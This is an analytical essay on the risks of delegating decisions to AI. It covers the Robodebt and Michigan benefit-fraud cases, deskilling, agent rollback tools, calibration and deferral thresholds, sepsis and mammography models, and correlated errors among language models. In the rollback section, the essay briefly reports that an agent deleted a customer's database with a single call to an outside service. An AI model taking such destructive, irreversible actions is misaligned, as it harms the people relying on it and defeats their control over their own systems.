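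Most of the people affected received nothing from the settlement. The agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited the case to people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people eligible. Of these, 3,206 filed claims, or about 8% of the original estimate. The judge considered the settlement full compensation for the people the lawyers could still represent. The others may have received refunds through the state's review, but the settlement did not compensate them for the harm the delay caused.

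### Robodebt

Australia used the Robodebt scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid social security. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Averaging a year's income across fortnights goes wrong for anyone with an uneven income. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax records show A$26,000 for the year, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If the person could not explain the discrepancy, the scheme treated the calculated overpayment as a debt.

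The government had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only in this way. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

Stopping Robodebt was harder than noticing that it was wrong. A tribunal had rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, and the government had received legal advice that the method was unlawful. The court considered the problem clear by 2017 at the latest, but the scheme continued for another two and a half years. Stopping it would have meant giving up expected savings, since the 2015 budget package that included it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

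The royal commission that investigated the scheme estimated that it cost the government A$971.4 million, including the cost of winding it back, and saved A$406.2 million. The net cost was about A$565 million, according to the passage quoted in the government transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The estimate does not include the wider costs to society.

It also predates most of the compensation. A first settlement in 2021 provided A$112 million, but 54% of recipients got less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Documents disclosed through the royal commission then supported a more serious claim, that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. If the government pays all of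 it, the net cost rises to about A$1.11 billion.

Up to A$60 million of that sum pays for administration, including working out who should get what. That is about 13 cents for every dollar of the A$475 million compensation fund. Another A$35 million comes out of the fund itself to pay the company that financed the litigation, so the people harmed are paying part of the cost of getting compensated.

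People wronged by robodebt are also waiting years for compensation. Those from whom the government collected money can choose a fixed A$1,750 without giving evidence of loss. Those who want more must usually document the harm and have their claims assessed individually. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028. People with the most serious losses may therefore wait longest, up to 13 years after the first wrong debts.

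The government has undone its decisions in the narrow sense that it has refunded the money or set the debts to zero. But the court recorded many deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement includes payments to bereaved people who became ill as a result. The judge wrote of suffering "for which no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

A current AI system that could read payslips would probably have made fewer errors than one that averaged annual income. Officials were also responsible for Robodebt's unlawful design, which better software would not have corrected. The errors in these cases became harder to put right because the systems made a large number of decisions, put the burden of objecting on the people affected, and continued after there was good reason to stop. These arrangements have little to do with the technology, and an agency could keep all three while using a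 much better model. Requiring a person to confirm each debt before collection would move some of the burden back to the agency, although the investigators' results in Michigan suggest that confirmation alone would leave many errors.

### Keeping people able to take the decision back

Stopping a system is harder when nobody can still do its work. PocketOS's customers got through a Saturday with calendars and emails because their staff knew how to handle a booking. If staff have lost the skill, an organisation has to retrain them or hire others before it can safely switch the system off, and until then it may have to keep using a system it knows is faulty.

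Bainbridge warned that operators' skills fade without use, and a colonoscopy study gives some evidence of how quickly this might happen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI to detect polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres used AI only on randomly chosen examination dates. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

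The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the true change could be small or very large. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If AI caused the whole difference, doctors who switched it off would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than they did before it was installed. But the study was observational, and the two periods involved different patients. The centres were also busier afterwards, with 1,382 colonoscopies compared with 795, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but this cannot rule out the effect of other changes over the same months. Sánchez's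 caution about relying on single studies of harm from medical AI applies here too.

The study also can't distinguish lost skill from lost attention. A doctor who has become used to the software marking polyps may search the screen less actively on days without it. Either problem would produce the same fall in detection, but the inattention might disappear within a week of switching the AI off, whereas a lost ability to recognise a flat, pale growth could take months to rebuild.

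One precaution is to have staff do some of the work unaided. If an assisted decision costs 6 and an unaided one 10, doing a tenth of the work by hand adds 0.40 to the average cost, a modest amount for being able to take the decision back from the AI. But the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate fell anyway. If the AI was responsible, regular practice is not enough by itself, and an organisation would also need to measure how well its staff perform unaided.

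### What software can restore

Tools that save and restore an agent's work can make it much easier to recover from some wrong decisions. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool of the same name that saves a checkpoint each time the agent's language model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the files in the agent's workspace and the task record the model is working from. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. The software then restores the files and the record, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

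The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a series of requirements. With GPT-5.4, an agent that could only carry on from its current position had a success rate of 62.2%, compared with 87.8% for an agent with AgentRewind. They also took 50 failed runs and gave each agent another chance from the point of failure. Carrying on rescued 8% of the runs, and rewinding rescued 30%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

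One task shows how rewinding saves work. An agent had to repair a software library and produce a catalogue of image files, leaving six deliberately damaged files untouched. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite them. One agent carried on and recreated damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. Another started over after each failure, which restored the files but discarded its finished repairs, and it still had not succeeded after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, so it recovered the files, kept the repairs and completed the task.

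Restoring only part of the earlier state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the researchers stopped restoring files but still restored everything else, the success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never rewound. The partially restored agents were working from a record that no longer matched their files.

The experiments made errors much easier for the agents to notice, because an automatic test identified the first requirement an agent had failed each time it submitted its work. Few workplaces have such a test, and the experiments on self-checking showed that agents find and repair their own errors much less reliably without one. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace and can't undo a network request or a call to an outside service. It would therefore not have restored PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted with a single call to Railway.

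When an agent has lasting memory, it takes more work to find everything a wrong decision has affected. Suppose the refund agent had stored a false rule, such as "customers may claim twice for late delivery", and used it for three days. Deleting the rule would leave in place any summaries or later rules the agent had derived from it. Staff would have to find those too, and review every refund that relied on the original rule or anything derived from it.

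Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents in *Always-On Agents* and called rollback "the rarest capability". Researchers have paid more attention to how agents store and retrieve information than to how to reverse the effects of a bad entry. The survey covers published research, which Ding and colleagues describe as a partial map of the field, so commercial products may do better. A company can check its own agent by planting a harmless false entry in a test copy of the agent's memory, letting the agent work for a day, and timing how long staff need to trace and remove every effect.

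## Whether the system's confidence tells good decisions from bad

An organisation can avoid some errors by having people decide the cases its AI system is most likely to get wrong. Deferral does this by passing a case to a person when the system's confidence is too low. It helps only if the system's confidence tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Measuring confidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes its strict definition of calibration from a 1982 paper by A. P. Dawid about weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A forecaster in a city where it rains on 30% of days could announce a 30% chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated,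 but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Researchers commonly use three measures:

- **Expected calibration error** is the average gap between confidence and success. The researcher groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group, and weights it by the number of answers. Suppose a system gives 95% confidence on 60 answers and gets 51 of them right (85%), and gives 70% on another 40 and gets 28 right (70%). The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the error is 0.06.
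- **The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given at 90% adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a bad one does not reveal which is at fault.
- **The AUROC**, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a system that predicts illness, it is the chance that a patient who falls ill has a higher score than one who does not.

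The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged. Staff can often fix bad calibration by replacing each confidence with the share of past answers at that confidence that were right. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because no relabelling can separate a right answer from a wrong one if both have the same confidence.

### When to pass a case to a person

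C. K. Chow published the classic analysis of this choice in 1970, for machines that recognise patterns and can decline to classify a difficult one. In the simplest case, a review costs *r*, an error costs *L*, and the reviewer is always right. If the system is calibrated and has confidence *c*, letting it decide costs (1 − *c*) × *L* on average. Review costs *r*. The system should therefore decide only when (1 − *c*) × *L* is no more than *r*, which means:

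*c* ≥ 1 − *r*/*L*

With a review cost of 20 and an error cost of 1,000, the threshold is 0.98. It falls to 0.80 if an error costs 100 and rises to 0.9998 if an error costs 100,000.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong in a share *e* of the cases passed on, the expected loss from review rises from *r* to *r* + *eL*, and the confidence the system needs to act without review falls to 1 − *r*/*L* − *e*. With a 5% error rate, it falls from 0.98 to 0.93. The cases passed on may be harder than average for people too, so a reviewer's overall error rate may understate *e*.

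A high confidence threshold leaves little room for miscalibration. If answers given at 99% confidence are right only 95% of the time, accepting each one costs an average of 50 in errors, while a review would have cost 20. Yet this gap adds at most 0.04 to the expected calibration error, which many people would consider small. To be 95% sure that a group of answers has an error rate below 2%, an organisation also needs to check about 150 of them and find no errors.

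### Why calibration alone is not enough

Suppose two systems are both right 90% of the time and perfectly calibrated. System C gives 90% confidence on every case. System D gives 99% on 80 of every 100 cases and 54% on the other 20.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Cases per 100 that clear a bar of 0.98 | 0 | 80 |
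| Cost per decision with deferral | 20 | 12 |

None of System C's answers meets the threshold, so a person has to review every decision, at a cost of 20 each. System D can decide 80 of every 100 cases without review. It makes 0.8 errors on those 80 on average, which cost 800, and reviewing the other 20 costs 400, so the average cost is 12 per decision. Letting either system decide every case would cost 100 per decision.

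If an error cost only 100, System C would meet the new threshold of 0.80 on every case, and its average cost would be 10. System D would still be cheaper, at 4.80, because a person would look at its doubtful cases. System C's confidence can only support delegating every case or none.

### Sepsis alerts at four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A high score triggers an alert, and clinicians decide what to do.

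The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, did badly at two emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it identified 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

Epic released a different kind of model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. The new model beat the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each one where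 the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to flag 60% of cases | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A model with an AUROC above 0.8 can still produce mostly false alerts because sepsis is rare. Out of 1,000 encounters at Michigan, about 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 25 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. So only 25 of the 188 flagged encounters involve sepsis.

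The burden is heavier for staff who want to know whether a patient will develop sepsis soon. They would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that begins within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 to find one that begins within four hours. Whether this is acceptable depends on the cost of a check. If a check costs 20 and finding a case early is worth 1,000, it is worth checking 35 alerts to find one case, but not 69. This calculation assumes that staff give every alert their full attention.

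*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the AUROC depends on the question being asked. The team ran the unadjusted model silently at three Boston-area hospitals, covering 31,951 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per hospitalisation. For patients who developed sepsis, that was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. This method is common, but nobody can select scores this way in advance, because it requires knowing who will develop sepsis.

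The researchers then tested each hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues' own tests of individual scores gave higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour period, perhaps because their sites had adjusted the model.

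Muting repeated alerts can make a system worse at predicting sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm can block the alert that would have come just before the sepsis.

### Why confidence may not hold at another site

A cut-off score of 14 flagged 60% of cases at Michigan, but Emory needed a cut-off of 37 to flag the same share. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's cut-off, and Emory's staff would have received more alerts with Michigan's.

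The same score can mean different risks at different hospitals, partly because the condition is more common at some than at others. Suppose a certain score is 15 times as likely in a patient who will develop sepsis as in one who will not. At a hospital where 1.8% of patients develop sepsis, a patient with that score has about a 22% chance of developing it. At a hospital where 6.4% do, the chance is about 51%. Someone who learned at the second hospital that the score means "about even odds" would greatly overestimate the risk at the first. A hospital can correct for this using its own records if it tracks outcomes.

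Differences in sepsis rates cannot explain the whole pattern, since MetroHealth had the lowest rate and one of the highest cut-offs. Wong and colleagues note that the model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at large referral hospitals with more complicated patients. Sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict. This reduces the model's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it, and recalibration cannot restore that ability.

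The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they obtain one. The researchers excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan for this reason, compared with 10% at Emory. The model may also affect the records used to judge it. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis includes those orders. The researchers found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

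### Sharing out mammograms by risk score

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier, used a risk score to decide how many radiologists read each examination. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every examination. In the other arm, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

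The trial's higher detection rate and lower workload did not show whether single reading missed more cancers. The best test is the number of interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results for 105,915 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers narrowly ruled out a 20% increase, as they had set out to do, but did not establish a reduction. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without. In both arms, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result.

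Some of the extra detections may not have helped the women screened. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have appeared later, so finding them early may help, but others might never have done harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the view that most would have appeared later, because most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

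The trial is good evidence that a score can safely direct human effort in this setting. The score only had to rank the scans usefully and did not have to be a true probability. A wrongly low score also did limited damage, because one radiologist still read the scan. The results therefore do not support leaving low-scoring scans unread. They also cannot separate the benefit of allocating readers by score from the benefit of the software's help in finding cancers.

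A software update can change what a score means even at the same site. In a later retrospective study, version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half would have gone to a single reader under the MASAI rule. A screening programme that adopts a new version needs to check its cut-off again, even if the new version is better.

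### What people do with the cases passed to them

Evaluations of deferral usually assume that people decide a deferred case as they would without an AI system. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by giving 259 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each calls for a different treatment.

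Each clinician decided three cases alone and then six with an AI model that gave a separate prediction for each cause. Some clinicians saw all the predictions. For the others, the software withheld some and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers chose what to withhold using the true diagnoses, not the model's confidence. They hid every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. No real system could identify its own errors so well, so this was close to a best case for deferral.

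The results cover the predictions that the software withheld or would have withheld:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients needing a treatment who did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients not needing a treatment who got it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions stopped them from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed as many necessary treatments as when they saw those predictions. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. In this condition, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

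Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other causes. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. All the clinicians did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could account for part of the increase.

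This means that *e* in the deferral rule can depend on the deferral. Clinicians were wrong in 38% of these decisions when they worked alone and in 45% after the model deferred. With a review cost of 20 and an error cost of 1,000, the bar would be 0.60 using the first error rate and 0.53 using the second. An organisation can measure *e* directly by checking a sample of deferred decisions. It might also pass on the whole case instead of a partly completed one with a gap. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in wildlife conservation in which the AI system gave either all its input or none, and deferral reduced the harm from its errors.

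### Confidence in language models

A language model can express confidence through the probabilities it assigns to words, or by writing a percentage when asked. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that the two can differ, and cites evidence that training on human feedback can make the written percentages more overconfident. A developer who wants to use deferral therefore has to choose one of these signals and test it.

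*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models act on the confidence they state. Models could answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ given in the instructions. The best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule again, because abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + λ points less. A penalty of 49 corresponds to the bar of 0.98.

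When the researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, the models kept answering almost everything, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made no real difference.

The researchers then used software outside the model to apply the rule, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, this improved all ten models' scores under high penalties. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

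However, all ten models scored below zero, the score a program would get by never answering. The remaining problem was that their confidence was inaccurate. Expected calibration errors on this benchmark ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average with a calibration error of 0.50. An external rule can make up for a model's failure to act on its confidence, but it cannot make the confidence accurate. The ten models are weaker than today's best, and the questions were unusually hard, so a company would have to repeat the test on its own system and tasks.

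### Whether scoring by accuracy encourages guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-stage explanation for why language models so often give a confident wrong answer when they could say "I don't know". These plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations.

The first concerns initial training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least about equal to the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should give wrong birthdays at least 20% of the time. This holds even if the text contains no errors.

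The second stage explains why later training does not remove the problem. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

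"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The deduction is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds the target.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects a simple safeguard. A model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. The test used 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of the time.

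The safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so it looks worse on an ordinary leaderboard. But the scores that Kalai and colleagues published with a 1-point penalty imply that wrong answers also fell, from about 28% to 9%. If an error costs $1,000 and having a person settle an unanswered question costs $20, the average cost per question drops from about $280 to $96.

This experiment shows that accuracy scoring can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but not that it caused the hallucinations. Establishing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them.

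### Replies to the argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that incentives cause language models to give false answers. In their view, a model continues patterns in text and cannot internally tell whether a statement is grounded in fact. Better scoring could change how often it produces "I don't know", but could not make it do so in the right cases. They recommend an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any it cannot confirm. They report that this prevented all false answers in their experiments.

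The strong form of this claim is hard to defend. Gemini produced both answers without an outside source of facts, yet comparing them removed about two-thirds of its errors and only about one in seven of its right answers. The model's outputs therefore contain some information about which answers are wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov's recommendation of an external check is easier to defend, although a checking program can only confirm facts in its store.

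*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some hallucination is unavoidable and that current scoring adds to it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These positions are close, since gaps in knowledge are unavoidable but a model that always abstained when it reached one would not hallucinate. In practice, it matters how well a model can recognise its gaps and how many useful answers it loses by abstaining.

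A model may also not respond to a stated penalty. The models in Wang and colleagues' tests ignored it. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the confidence target rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points. Stating the stakes in the question therefore doesn't replace training a model to act on them. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence target, and that their scheme treats all errors on a question as equally serious.

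Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objects on commercial grounds. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Xing argues that users would soon abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance 30% of the time, and that estimating uncertainty takes considerably more computing. Both concerns apply to the safeguard in the experiment, which left about 30% of questions unanswered with Gemini and required two answers and a comparison instead of one answer.

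The objection is stronger for a consumer chatbot than for a delegated decision. A chatbot's maker may lose a customer when the chatbot declines to answer and lose nothing when it gives a confident wrong answer. An insurer that lets a system settle claims pays for the wrong settlements, so it has a reason to pay for extra computing and for staff to handle the 30%. That reason is weaker if customers bear most of the cost of errors, and the insurer may then set the confidence threshold too low.

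## Whether errors happen together

The rule for passing a case to a person applies to one decision at a time. An organisation that delegates thousands of decisions also has to know whether errors happen separately or together.

Errors can happen together in three ways. One system can repeat an error across many cases. If an insurer's software misreads a date format, it will wrongly refuse every claim that uses that format. Different systems can fail on the same case, as when three banks with different software all refuse the same creditworthy applicant. A checker can also miss the system's errors, either because both learned the same false rule or because the system's advice misleads a human checker.

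When one system repeats an error or several systems share it, losses that would have been scattered happen together. An insurer whose system repeats an error has to reopen thousands of claims at once, and an applicant wrongly rejected by one bank has no other bank to try if they all share the error. If a checker misses the same errors as the system it checks, the organisation still pays for the check and relies on it, but the check doesn't stop those errors.

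### How correlation changes the numbers

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two errors. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The share of errors that two checkers both miss is the share they would both miss by chance plus the excess due to correlation between their misses. Two checkers that each miss 5% of errors will both miss 0.25% of errors if their misses are independent, but about 2.6% if their misses correlate at 0.5. In the correlated case, the second checker misses more than half of the errors that got past the first.

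System B's reviewers miss 5% of its errors, or five per 1,000 decisions, and each missed error causes 1,000 in harm. A second, independent checker with the same miss rate would cut the harm by 4.75 per decision. If the checker's misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the reviewers' misses, it would cut the harm by only about 2.40. If the second check costs 3 per decision, it is worth paying for only if its misses are close to independent of the reviewers'.

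For a panel of *N* judges with an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures its random scatter. Averaging *N* independent opinions divides the variance by *N*, and a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the result by 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ. Ten judges correlated at 0.68 therefore count as about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.5. The formula measures how much averaging reduces scatter, not how accurate a majority vote is.

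The same multiplier applies to repeated errors. If the errors that System B lets through are independent, their number per 1,000 decisions has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2.2. If every pair of decisions has a correlation of just 0.01, which is too weak to notice in any one pair, the standard deviation more than triples to about 7.4.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to fleets of AI agents. If each agent runs its own model, a fault affects only that agent, and losses average out as the fleet grows. Adding agents doesn't give this protection when they all share a model, because a fault in it reaches every agent at once. The paper's numbers are illustrative, because nobody has worked out how to estimate the relevant quantities from real markets.

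*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of shared exposure from contagion, in which trouble at one firm spreads to others through their financial links. Cutting those links can stop contagion, but it does not help firms that already have the same fault.

### Programs written separately

Long before language models existed, software engineers tried to make software safer by using several versions of a program. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version, and the computer runs them all and takes a majority vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

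In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In their experiment, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than independence predicted. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount and repeat the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

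Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to coding agents, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases. They then ran those 48 programs on a million inputs, and 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

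Programs written in different programming languages often failed together. Of the 146 such pairs whose failures the researchers could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was in geometry. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so these programs rejected points that do fit. Geometry had also caused many of the shared failures in 1986. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which changing the model or language would not remove.

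Voting still reduced failures. The 17,296 possible groups of three programs failed an average of 131 times each, compared with 387 for a single program. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

The published figures also show that voting removed most of the individual mistakes but left the shared one almost unchanged. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. One program had 10,469 failures, over half of the single-program total. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, and the gain from voting would look much smaller. But that program had passed the entry test, so nobody could have known to exclude it, and voting protects against this kind of surprise.

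The experiment used one specification and one attempt per combination, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. It is still good evidence that separate authorship does not guarantee independent mistakes.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

Language models often make the same mistakes, though companies that use several often assume that models from different developers will make different ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' published answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a dataset of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. In another dataset, of 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

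Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. This may be partly because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and better models rule out the implausible ones. When models' errors are correlated, adding a second model gives less protection than it would if the errors were independent.

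The pattern persists in models from 2026. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models used to judge which of two answers is better. The table shows the results on 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
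| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Greater accuracy reduces joint failures even though the stronger models' errors are more correlated. By the formula for joint misses, any two of the three stronger models would both be wrong on about 5% of the pairs, compared with about 16% for any two of the small models. The reduction is much smaller than it would be if the errors were independent, since two independent judges with 92% accuracy would both be wrong on only 0.6%.

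AI models' forecasting errors also tend to happen together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier work in which the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

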